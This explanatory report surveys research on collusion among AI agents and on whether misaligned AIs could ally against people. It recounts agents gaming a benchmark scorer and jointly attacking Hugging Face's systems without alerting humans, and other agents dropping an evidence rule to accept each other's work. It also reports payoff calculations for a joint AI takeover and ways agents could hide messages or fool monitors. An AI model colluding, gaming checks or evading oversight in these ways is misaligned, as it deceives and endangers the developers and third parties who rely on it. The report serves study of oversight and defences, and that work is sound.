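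The agents carried this conclusion forward in their memories. Cahyono removed either the past messages, the private notes or the reasons given for verdicts from both agents' memories. For GPT-6-Luna, removing the messages ended collusion, and removing the reasons cut it to 26%. DeepSeek colluded about as often whichever part was removed. Removing the private notes made little difference for any of the models, although Luo and colleagues found that such notes preceded the first violation. The notes may matter mainly at the start, before the agents have a record of accepted work and reasons for accepting it.

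The most effective remedy was to make the rule possible to follow. Cahyono told the agents that they could now send complete logs, and made Bob's work faulty for three episodes. Across the three models, Alice accepted the faulty work in only 2 of 135 cases, so she was not simply repeating her earlier verdicts. In another test that supports this, agents that had mostly rejected work began accepting it almost at once when a new rule allowed them to rely on summaries.

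Cahyono studied only pairs that had colluded within ten episodes, so the results may overstate how persistent collusion is in general. The agents also kept a full transcript of earlier episodes, while many real systems keep a shortened record. In a small pilot with GPT-6-Luna, collusion lasted only as long as the agents could remember episodes that had brought a reward.

### Training agents to wait for the evidence

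A developer cannot always repair the channel, so Luo and colleagues changed the agents instead. An obvious approach would be to train them with an extra penalty for accepting faulty work. Suppose a right verdict earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 1, and accepting faulty work loses a further *λ*. If the work is correct with probability *p*, accepting without evidence still pays better on average unless

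*λ* > (4*p* − 2)/(1 − *p*).

The better the agents are at their tasks, the larger the penalty needed to make them check each other. It has to exceed about 11 if 87% of the work is correct, and 36 if 95% is.

The training method, called PROVE, avoids this by making the reward for a verdict depend on the evidence behind it. An agent with the complete log earns 1 point for a right verdict and loses 1 for a wrong one. Without the complete log, it gets nothing for rejecting and loses 1 point for accepting, even if the work is correct. It therefore does better by rejecting whenever the log is missing, however skilled the other agent is. These points are used only in training, and during the game the agents see the same rewards and feedback as before.

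Luo and colleagues trained Qwen3.6-27B on 192 interactions of six episodes each, then tested it on ten new sequences of ten episodes. Before training, both agents accepted without the log in 65 of the 100 test episodes, and after training they did so in one. They solved their own tasks about as often as before (86.5%, compared with 87.0% before training), because the training also rewarded correct work. Without this reward, task success fell and collusion fell less.

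In games where the log could be sent, the trained agents accepted 92.3% of the work for which they received it, almost the same as before training, so they had not simply learned to reject everything. Even when paired with an untrained agent, they accepted work without the log in only 8.5% of their verdicts, while their partner did so in 69%.

The trained agents still received feedback that most of their rejections were wrong, but they were less likely to relax the rule in response. Before training, agents that received this feedback wrote a note relaxing the rule 78% of the time, and they acted on 72% of those notes in the next episode. After training, they wrote such notes 32% of the time and acted on 9% of them.

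PROVE needs a rule whose evidence a computer can check, such as "accept only after the tests pass" rather than "accept only if the argument is convincing." It also needs a record of that evidence that the agents cannot alter. The training does not make a bad rule useful. When no log can get through, a pair of agents that follows the rule rejects all work, including the 87% that is correct.

### Measuring collusion by its results

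Alice and Bob are easy to catch because they have one rule and anyone can see whether they broke it. But in most joint work, the participants can choose among many acceptable actions. *COLOSSEUM* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) therefore measures collusion by regret, the difference between the best available result and the actual one. Its tasks have a known joint reward and include scheduling meetings, assigning software jobs and transferring patients between hospitals.

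If the best plan would bring a team 100 points and the team gets 90, its overall regret is 10. Collusion or incompetence could explain the loss, so Nakamura and colleagues also compare how the agents fared. For each agent, they calculate how much more it could have earned by changing its own action while everyone else's stayed the same. Suppose each member of a suspected coalition could have earned 1 more point on average, and each of the other agents 4 more. The coalition's advantage is then 4 − 1 = 3. A positive number means its members came closer than the others to the best they could do.

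In their main experiment, Nakamura and colleagues gave two agents a private channel without telling them to collude, and compared the results with those of a team that had only a public channel. The pair's advantage rose with 11 of 19 models, which Nakamura and colleagues call "unprompted collusion". That count is weak evidence, because chance alone would have raised the advantage with about half of the models even if the channel had made no difference. A private channel also lets two agents exchange more information, which could help them even if they meant no harm. When the pair was told to maximise its combined reward, its advantage rose with 15 of the 19 models.

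A monitor that reads only messages can miss collusion or report it where there is none. When the pair had no instructions to collude, a language model that scored the conversations for signs of collusion gave clearly higher scores with only 2 of the 19 models. Nakamura and colleagues also describe "collusion on paper", in which agents plan to collude in their messages but often choose ordinary actions. A monitor therefore needs to compare what agents write with what they do. In the hospital task, it should watch the agent that allocates shared resources most closely, because coalitions that included that agent achieved their aims more reliably.

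Agents that know they are competing also accept private channels. In *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents*, Zeng and Rudzicz (2026) offered players in a bluffing game a secret way to coordinate with one other player, and told them it was unfair to the rest. Ten of twelve models accepted at least 98% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused all of these offers, but accepted every time when the offer did not mention unfairness. GPT-4.1 accepted every offer of secret advice, but only 3% of the offers led to an alliance because it usually chose Claude as its partner, and Claude refused.

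### The agents that found each other

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing colluded on a much larger scale. OpenAI had given tens of thousands of agents tasks from ExploitGym, a cybersecurity benchmark. Each agent had to break into a test program using one specified flaw and retrieve a piece of data as proof. By accident, an estimated 30% to 40% of the programs could not be broken into that way. OpenAI intended the agents to work in isolation.

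METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reconstructs what happened between 7 and 13 July. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, worked with a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. On 8 July an agent concluded that its task was impossible, found that it could leave messages where other agents would see them, and asked for ideas. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages on this improvised message board. By 13 July about 1,200 agents had used it to send more than 70,000 messages and files.

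The agents soon found a way to produce the required proof for any task without doing the task. But they had read the paper that introduced the benchmark and concluded from it that an automated scorer would also check how they had obtained the proof. They spent most of their effort learning how this scorer worked and how to deceive it. OpenAI had not set up such a check, so any of them could have passed by submitting the proof they already had.

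The agents searched for clues at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, where they tried to find private records of how ExploitGym was scored. About 700 agents took part in an attack on the company's systems, most of them from 11 July. More than 90% of the 533 agents that had already been on the board for at least four hours joined in. At about 01:30 on 12 July many agents stopped running at the same moment, for reasons METR could not determine, and Hugging Face locked out the rest the next day.

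The agents colluded against OpenAI, which relied on them to work separately. Their collusion made the attack on Hugging Face possible, but they did not collude against Hugging Face, because it had never relied on them to compete with or check one another.

### Coordinators, holds and vetoes

The agent that started the board had little of its computing budget left. On 9 July another agent with the same task and a much larger budget introduced itself, and the first agent passed on its notes. METR calls the second agent PHASEONE[big] because OpenAI redacted part of its name. PHASEONE[big] complained that there were "too many duplicate efforts" and began dividing up the work. It sent hundreds of assignments, about 10% of those on the board while it was active, and the agents that accepted them often gave parts of the work to others. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work that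 originated with it. Other agents took over coordination for the attack on Hugging Face.

The agents also developed rules for sharing equipment and files. An agent could declare itself the "owner" of something, post HOLD to ask others not to touch it, or post VETO to stop a plan. In one case, a file that a team needed disappeared, and its owner did not respond. A teammate had a copy but hesitated to break the rule that only the owner could replace the file. It looked up what another agent had done in a similar situation, announced a countdown, and replaced the file when nobody objected. The owner later returned and thanked the teammate.

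The rules sometimes failed. One agent gave the others about 40 seconds to veto a risky plan, got no reply and went ahead. Another found that somebody had overwritten its work despite a HOLD, and suspected a "reckless or malign" colleague. On 13 July an agent admitted it had accidentally posted under another's name and set off an action nobody wanted. Some agents then began signing important messages with cryptographic keys so others could verify the sender. At least 19 agents posted keys and sent 429 signed messages, though at least one recipient acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

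Breaking a HOLD carried no penalty like those that pirates or prison gangs imposed. METR's account includes apologies and complaints, but no system of punishment. The rules resembled the convention of driving on one side of the road, which most people follow to avoid collisions.

### Risking one's own task

Some experiments required an agent to risk failing its own task. In one type, an agent had to disable the program it was supposed to break into and see whether a substitute loaded. If none did, the agent could no longer complete its task. The coordinator assigned recruiters to find agents with little budget left and persuade them to volunteer.

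One recruit promised to take part, then tried to delay for two hours. A recruiter told it that it had nothing to lose and that the result would "save hundreds". The recruit wrote privately that its "gut" was against throwing away its remaining budget, but it decided to honour its promise. METR did not confirm that it went through with the test. In another case, one agent urged a second to try something that might permanently shut the second agent down. The second agent agreed, announced the test on the board and never reported back. Other agents then warned everyone not to repeat the test.

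The agents were still self-interested. The one that first proposed a way to gather evidence about the scorer prepared an ambitious version of the test for itself, then removed it minutes before submitting because it estimated that the test was more likely to ruin its own result than to help.

A few agents refused on ethical grounds. One recognised the attack on Hugging Face as malicious and did not take part. Another kept using stolen access but would not restart or delete the company's machines. When an agent asked the board whether it could email a researcher to request data, a second agent vetoed the idea as manipulation, and the first obeyed. Such objections rarely changed what agents did. METR found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that tried. One agent acknowledged that the attack was outside its task and continued because "task impossible, peers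 doing it".

### How much the investigators could check

Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI. They and the company agreed on seven questions to examine. OpenAI set the period they could cover and could redact non-public information from their report. METR took no payment, and states that the report notes every redaction important to its conclusions. The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' private reasoning, which they estimate cover a little over 90% of the activity on the board. Agents had altered small parts of about 7% of the transcripts.

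Nobody could read that much text in six days, so the investigators relied on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had also taken part in the attack. These assistants made mistakes and tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents they were studying. The investigators warn that this may have made the cooperation look more impressive than it was, and they could not rule out deliberate deception. It is therefore more certain how many messages were sent, and that the attack happened, than why any particular agent joined. The investigators also could not run new tests on the main model or examine how its training had produced this behaviour.

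### What held the group together

The agents had little to bargain over. One agent could pass its task without lowering another's score, and a discovery was as useful to the hundredth agent as to the first. The agents therefore could not gain by expelling anyone, whereas if three gangs in a city have to divide a fixed amount of money, two of them may gain by expelling the third.

The agents also had a common obstacle. OpenAI found that 93% of the tasks discussed on the board came from the hardest 22% (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). A task in that group was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as an easier one. Because the agents wanted the same information about the scorer, they had little reason to lie to each other, and they could often test each other's reports.

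A shared interest does not fully explain why agents took risks for the group. Suppose an agent has a 1% chance of passing, and an experiment would end that chance but raise the chances of 200 others by one percentage point each. The group would lose 0.01 expected passes and gain 2, but an agent that cares only about its own score should still refuse. Many volunteers believed they had already ruined their chances, which made the sacrifice small, but they still had to give some weight to the others' success or to the coordinator's instructions.

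Both motives appear in the transcripts. Some agents wrote about helping "peers", and one wrote that it should "obey collective". METR's assistants examined 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour. They found that 97 wanted information about the scorer or access to it, 25 were following an assignment or division of labour, and 21 wanted to help the group. An agent could have several motives. Agents rarely made explicit trades, in which one helped another in return for help.

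Training may have encouraged this. According to Forlini, OpenAI trains its agents to talk to each other, and unintended communication "rose sharply" during training. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on the same internal research model, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. Agents that run on the same model are likely to reason alike, understand each other's abbreviated messages and agree on what is worth doing. The evidence cannot separate these effects from a general willingness to help.

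The incident is strong evidence that AI agents can cooperate on a large scale without courts, hostages or threats. Within five days of finding each other, several hundred agents had shared discoveries, divided up work and sometimes given up their own chances. But the incident is weak evidence about agents with opposed goals, because these agents faced almost none of the things that make cooperation difficult for rivals. Their conflicts were about overwritten files and mistaken identities, not about who should benefit.

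A more demanding test would give the agents the same impossible tasks but let only the best 100 pass. Each agent would then have a reason to hide discoveries, mislead the others and send someone else to take the risks. If they still shared information and volunteered for dangerous experiments, that would be much stronger evidence of how agents behave when their goals conflict.

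## Would AI systems with different goals ally against people?

The agents that attacked Hugging Face could all succeed together. Suppose instead that several capable AI systems have goals that conflict with one another and with what people want. People might try to exploit those conflicts by having each system check the others, but the systems might do better by cooperating against people.

### Drexler's case for separate roles

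In *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* (2025), the engineer Eric Drexler argues that people can prevent such an alliance by design. He objects to the usual picture of people facing a single, united group of machines, because highly capable AI systems do not have to be all-purpose agents. Some could compete to propose plans, and others could compete to find faults in them. People would then choose a plan, specialised systems would carry it out, and others would monitor the results.

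Drexler lists six conditions that make collusion easier: there are few participants, the scheme works even if some refuse, the participants have similar histories and goals, they can communicate freely, they make repeated decisions that others can observe, and they all know that these conditions hold. Designers can reverse each one. For example, a system that answers every question without memory of earlier ones cannot reward or punish another system for its previous answers.

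Adding critics helps only if they reach their verdicts independently. Suppose ten AI critics examine a dangerous plan, and each has a 20% chance of exposing it. If their verdicts are independent, the chance that at least one exposes the plan is about 89%. If they are copies of one model and always agree, that chance is still 20%.

Drexler disputes the claim that advanced AI systems would inevitably collude, so he needs only one practical design that prevents collusion. He also thinks companies have other reasons to adopt most of that design's features, since diverse critics improve the quality of answers. But companies also want agents that remember, communicate and work for days, and attempts to isolate agents can fail, as OpenAI's did in July 2026.

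The design is less convincing for systems far more capable than the people who build them. If all the systems would gain by cooperating, each has a reason to look for ways around the barriers between them, and designers can block only the ways they have thought of. People must also decide which to believe when a critic and a proposer disagree. They can do this if the critic points to a flaw they can check, but not if they understand neither side's argument.

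### The case for an alliance

*A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans*, a LessWrong post, argues the opposite. It describes two colonial powers that hate each other and a local tribe that tries to exploit their rivalry by offering to help one trap the other in return for protection. The offer is sensible, but the two powers understand each other better than either understands the tribe, and they meet much more often. Between meetings with the tribe, they bargain over other matters, work out what the tribe is planning and make each other better offers. They eventually settle at the tribe's expense, although they still hate each other.

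According to the post, AI systems would have the same advantage over people, because they could negotiate faster and in more detail. They might also hide messages in ordinary text, or reason so similarly that each could predict, without communicating, what the others would agree to. The post describes these possibilities as plausible but not necessary to its argument.

Fast negotiation does not make promises binding. If two AIs took control from people, nobody could then force them to share it. But they might ally even if they expected to fight each other afterwards. Suppose A and B each get 5 from continuing to work for people. If they seize control together, they will fight over a prize worth 100. Each has an even chance of winning and loses 10 in the fighting, so each expects 0.5 × 100 − 10 = 40. If a failed attempt leaves both with 0, each prefers to try when the chance of success is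 above 12.5%. A binding promise to share equally would lower that threshold only to 10%. In this example, whether they ally depends much more on their chance of defeating people than on whether they trust each other.

Trust matters more if one AI is much stronger. If A would win the later fight with probability 0.95, B would expect −5 from fighting, so it would surrender and get 0. B would therefore rather keep the 5 it gets from people than ally with A, unless A can bind itself to give B a share.

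A comment on the post makes a stronger objection, that some of the AIs may partly share people's goals. Those AIs would have a reason to form a coalition with one another and with people, while the rest could form only an alliance of convenience. In the colonial story, neither power cares about the tribe, and one powerful ally that did care could have changed the outcome. To benefit from such a coalition, people would need at least one capable AI that partly shares their goals, and a way to recognise it.

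### Programs that read each other's code

AIs may be able to bind themselves in a way that people cannot, by showing each other their code. In 2004, the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz analysed games in which each player submits a program that reads the other player's program and then chooses an action. Two programs form a program equilibrium if neither player can gain by submitting a different one.

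Suppose A and B play a single round of the prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs used earlier: 3 each for keeping the bargain, 1 each for betraying, and 5 for a lone betrayer, whose victim gets 0. Both submit this program:

*If the other program is identical to this one, keep the bargain. Otherwise, betray.*

The programs match, so both players cooperate and each gets 3. If A instead submits a program that always betrays, B's program detects the difference and betrays too, and A gets only 1. Neither can gain by switching, so they cooperate without a court, a hostage or future dealings. The usual argument for betrayal fails because A can no longer change its action while B's stays the same.

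This equilibrium is fragile. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that even an irrelevant change, such as adding a comment to one program, makes the other defect against it. Two companies working separately would almost never write identical programs.

A program could instead run the other player's program and copy its choice. But if both do this, A's program runs B's, which runs A's, and so on forever. Conitzer and Oesterheld describe a simple fix, which Oesterheld published in 2019. With probability 1%, the program keeps the bargain without running the other program. Otherwise it runs the other program and copies the result. When two such programs meet, the chain ends after about 100 runs on average, when one keeps the bargain without running the other. Each earlier program in the chain then copies that choice, so both players keep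 the bargain. A player who always betrays this program gets 5 one time in a hundred and 1 otherwise, for an average of 1.04.

Other programs search for a mathematical proof that the opponent will keep the bargain, and keep it themselves if they find one. Two such programs cooperate rather than wait for each other, because of a result called Löb's theorem. The theorem states that if a logical system can prove "if this statement is provable, it is true", then it can prove the statement. Here, the statement is that both programs keep the bargain. If a proof of it existed, both programs would find the proof and keep the bargain, which would make the statement true. So by the theorem, a proof exists, and both programs find it.

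*A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) shows that three kinds of proof-searching program and the simulating program can all cooperate with one another, so the players do not have to choose the same method. The program that requires an exact copy of itself cooperates with none of them.

Cooperation between programs that simulate each other is harder in larger groups. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) explains that with three players, each program may have to run the other two. Each run then starts almost two more on average, so the number of runs tends to grow instead of dying out.

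### Reading a neural network

The programs in these proofs are a few lines long, while a language model's behaviour depends on billions of numbers, called weights, that come from training. Two AIs could compare files to confirm that they run on identical weights, but they might still have different instructions or memories.

*Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) identifies several obstacles to cooperation through full transparency. Agents rarely have complete access to each other. Even if they did, one network would have to take as input another at least as large as itself, while most successful networks are far larger than their inputs. Transparency also allows many equilibria, including some that are worse for everyone than those of the original game, so the agents would still have to settle on one.

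The paper's alternative is to show agents only a score for how different their decision rules are. Suppose each agent picks a threshold and cooperates unless the score exceeds it. The score is the gap between the two thresholds plus a random error between 0 and 1, which differs for each agent. If both pick a threshold of 1, both always cooperate. If A lowers its threshold to 0.9, A betrays 20% of the time, but the gap also makes B betray 10% of the time. In the paper's version of the prisoner's dilemma, a lone betrayer gets 4, so A's average payoff falls from 3 to 2.9. If a lone betrayer got 5 instead, A's average payoff would rise to 3.08 and the arrangement would fail.

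Simple networks did not easily learn to cooperate in this way. Those that started with random weights and adapted to each other generally ended up betraying one another. Networks that had first learned to cooperate with copies of themselves reached partial cooperation.

Language models can avoid the problem of reading weights by writing ordinary code to act for them. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) gave models 239 programs for playing the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked them to predict whether each program would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperated. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right about 88% of the time, and 84% when the researchers scrambled every name in the code. In a second experiment, agents wrote programs and then rewrote them after reading their opponent's previous program. Agents told to deceive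 did not do much better than their opponents.

In these experiments, the program that an agent submitted always chose its moves. Elsewhere, an AI could show a rival an honest program and then act through a different one. Showing the program works as a commitment only if the rival can verify that nothing else controls the AI's actions. *A Common-Sense Case* assumes that much more capable AIs would learn to state their own goals exactly and prove them to one another. That would make an alliance between unequal AIs much easier, but nobody has shown that such proofs are possible for neural networks. If people learned to verify AIs' goals first, they could use the same method to decide which AIs to trust.

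### Promises between systems that can be copied and reset

AIs that cannot read each other might rely on the methods that cartels and criminals use. In *A Criminology of Machines*, Campedelli (2025) asks whether theories of crime developed for people are enough to explain AI agents. Those theories may fall short because people can copy an AI, return it to an earlier state or edit its memory.

Repeated dealings restrain an agent only if its memory or its goal persists from one round to the next. An agent that forgets earlier rounds cannot retaliate for what happened in them. If an agent cares only about rounds it will remember, the risk of a memory reset lowers its discount factor, as the risk of arrest did for the two smugglers. An AI that pursues a lasting change in the world may look further ahead, because later copies with the same goal could benefit from an agreement it keeps today.

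Hostages also become less reliable. An AI could reveal to a partner that it has sabotaged its developer's work, much as La Torre's gunmen gave each other evidence of murder. But the developer might erase the partner's memory and destroy this hostage without knowing it existed. An AI that hands over valuable files as a hostage can keep a copy, so it loses nothing if it breaks its word.

Copies of the same model are the nearest equivalent to kin among AI systems. If one copy reports that another has hidden goals, the developer will suspect every copy, including the informant, so each has a strong reason to stay silent. But copies can also be rivals if each tries to get the highest score for itself.

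An AI that meets a copy of itself may also reason that the copy will probably make the same choice. If it thinks this has probability *r*, it can expect an average payoff of 3*r* from keeping the bargain and *r* + 5(1 − *r*) from betraying. Keeping the bargain then looks better when *r* is above 5/7, or about 71%. Conitzer and Oesterheld explain that philosophers disagree about this reasoning. It is valid under evidential decision theory, because the AI's choice is evidence about the copy's. Under causal decision theory it is not, because the AI's choice doesn't cause the copy's, and betrayal gives a higher payoff whatever the copy does. Whether copies cooperate therefore depends on how they reason as well as on what they want.

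Violence is less effective against software than against people, because deleting one copy achieves little if others are running or somebody has a backup. An AI could still threaten to alter a partner's weights, cut off its computing power or obstruct its goals, but only if the AI making the threat controls the necessary machines.

Reputation depends on a lasting identity. An AI that cheats can return under a new name or with slightly different weights, like a scammer, or "ripper," who rejoins a criminal forum. But if thousands of copies openly run on one model, others can learn from a single betrayal to distrust them all. The copies would then be held jointly responsible, as members of a prison gang are, though they might have no way to discipline one another.

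AIs may find it easier than criminals to use an arbitrator. Two rivals could show their private information to a copy of a third model, which would propose a division and then erase what it had seen. *A Common-Sense Case* suggests that AIs could go further and build a successor whose goals are a weighted mixture of their own, then give it all their resources. If each could verify the successor's goals, none would have to trust the others afterwards. People could not safely join, because they could not check whether the successor would serve them. The post acknowledges that each AI might sabotage the project to favour its own goals.

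A developer who controls the AIs' copies and memories can disrupt most of these arrangements by erasing memories and choosing which agents meet. AIs that controlled their own records could keep exact histories, confirm that they were dealing with the same partner as before, and hire arbitrators that forget what they learn.

### People as a rival bidder

People could try to offer each AI more for exposing a takeover plan than it expects to gain from joining. In the example with equally strong AIs, suppose a joint takeover has a 30% chance of success. Each AI then expects 0.3 × 40 = 12 from taking part, so a reward of 20 for exposing the plan would be better, although it is far less than the 100 at stake. As with leniency for cartels, each AI would also have to consider that the other might report first. But if an AI might get nothing after reporting, it should accept the offer only if it thinks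 the chance of receiving the reward is above 60%.

*Making deals with early schemers* (Stastny, Järviniemi and Shlegeris, Redwood Research, 2025) proposes making deals with AIs that secretly pursue goals their developers would reject but that are too weak to take over. Such an AI has at most about a 1% chance of gaining significant control of the future, and a more capable model will soon replace it. It could help its successor and hope for a reward, but the successor may have different goals and can't promise anything because it doesn't exist yet, whereas people can negotiate with the AI now.

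In return for payment, an AI could show how it evades oversight, stop sabotaging safety research, point out security flaws or reveal the signals it uses to collude. This would give people evidence to use before deploying the next model. Stastny and colleagues apply Fearon's three explanations for war to these deals and conclude that the main obstacle is making promises credible.

An AI has good reasons to doubt such an offer. It cannot sue if people break the deal, and once it has revealed its goals, it cannot make people forget them. By default, it will not remember the negotiation. It may also know that researchers train AIs to believe invented facts, so even convincing documents about a deal could be false.

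Stastny and colleagues suggest that an independent foundation could hold the payment, with trustees obliged to represent the AI's interests, so that the AI depends less on the company. Developers could also build a record of keeping smaller promises and pay immediately for help they can check immediately. A larger reward can make up for some doubt about whether it will be paid, though an extremely generous one may be less believable. Payment should also depend on whether the AI had hidden goals and could help, since a harmless model might falsely claim to have such goals.

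*A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* gives more weight to two other problems. People may be unable to verify that the AI has kept its side of the deal, and the two sides may have too little to gain from a deal. An ambitious AI may want things that a company cannot promise because they belong to its government or to future generations. If AI improves very quickly, a model may also soon go from being controllable without a deal to being too powerful to accept anything developers can reasonably offer. The post recommends deals that both sides can complete soon, such as paying an AI to identify its past sabotage.

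Salib and Goldstein (2026) would instead give AIs the right to make contracts enforceable in court, own property and sue for harm, as companies can. They argue that under present law, people and AIs are likely to face a prisoner's dilemma in which each side does better by disabling or destroying the other. According to the abstract of *AI Rights for Human Safety*, these rights would let the two sides make many small exchanges, so each would lose future trade by attacking the other. In an earlier version, they add that merely protecting AIs from needless harm would do little to make people safer.

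Future trade restrains an AI only while it expects to gain more from trading than from taking over. If its power is growing, people face the same commitment problem as the weaker side in the territorial dispute. Human courts cannot enforce a contract against an AI that has taken over. Owning property would give an AI more to lose in a conflict but also more resources to start one. The law would also have to decide who owns a payment when a company runs a thousand copies of the AI that earned it.

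### Adapting the tools used against cartels

*Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI* (January 2026) sorts human measures against collusion into sanctions, leniency, monitoring, market design and governance, and proposes AI versions of each. Developers could reduce the rewards of agents that collude or take away their tools, reward agents that report collusion, log every message and action, limit communication, and rotate models between tasks. The paper surveys these ideas and does not test them together, but it cites a simulation by Chica and colleagues in which collusion between pricing agents fell towards zero as the penalty for charging above-average prices rose.

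Investigators can restart AI agents from a saved point and change one thing, as Cahyono did with Alice and Bob. This is an advantage over investigating people, because investigators cannot make a cartel repeat a meeting with one member missing.

The paper describes four main obstacles. The first is attribution. It can be hard to tell which agent, or which part of an agent's training, produced a joint result. Several companies may also have built, adapted and run the agents, which would make it unclear whom to hold responsible.

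Another obstacle is that a model's identity is easy to change. If a developer penalises a model, somebody can change its weights by 1% and release it as a new one with no record. Sanctions and leniency both become ineffective if the agent that would face a future penalty can disappear.

Collusion is also difficult to distinguish from useful cooperation, or from agents acting alike because they had similar training. Suppose 100 of 10,000 interactions involve collusion, and a monitor detects 90% of those but wrongly flags 5% of the rest. It will raise 90 correct alarms and 495 false ones. If the developer punishes agents for every alarm, they may stop cooperating on legitimate work.

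Finally, agents can adapt to the monitor by varying their behaviour, hiding messages or learning which signs bring penalties. Random audits make this harder, but agents might be able to manipulate automated overseers.

Leniency has further problems when the informants are AIs. An agent might falsely accuse a competitor, or two agents might collude and take turns reporting each other to collect rewards. An agent that learned to collude by trial and error may also have no scheme it could confess to, because it may not internally represent its behavior as collusion.

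Some of these tools interfere with each other. Erasing an agent's memory after every task prevents it from rewarding a partner later, but an agent whose goal covers only its current task also has no reason to avoid a penalty in the next one. The memoryless systems Drexler recommends would therefore be harder to deter with future sanctions, so developers would have to rely more on preventing collusion within each task.
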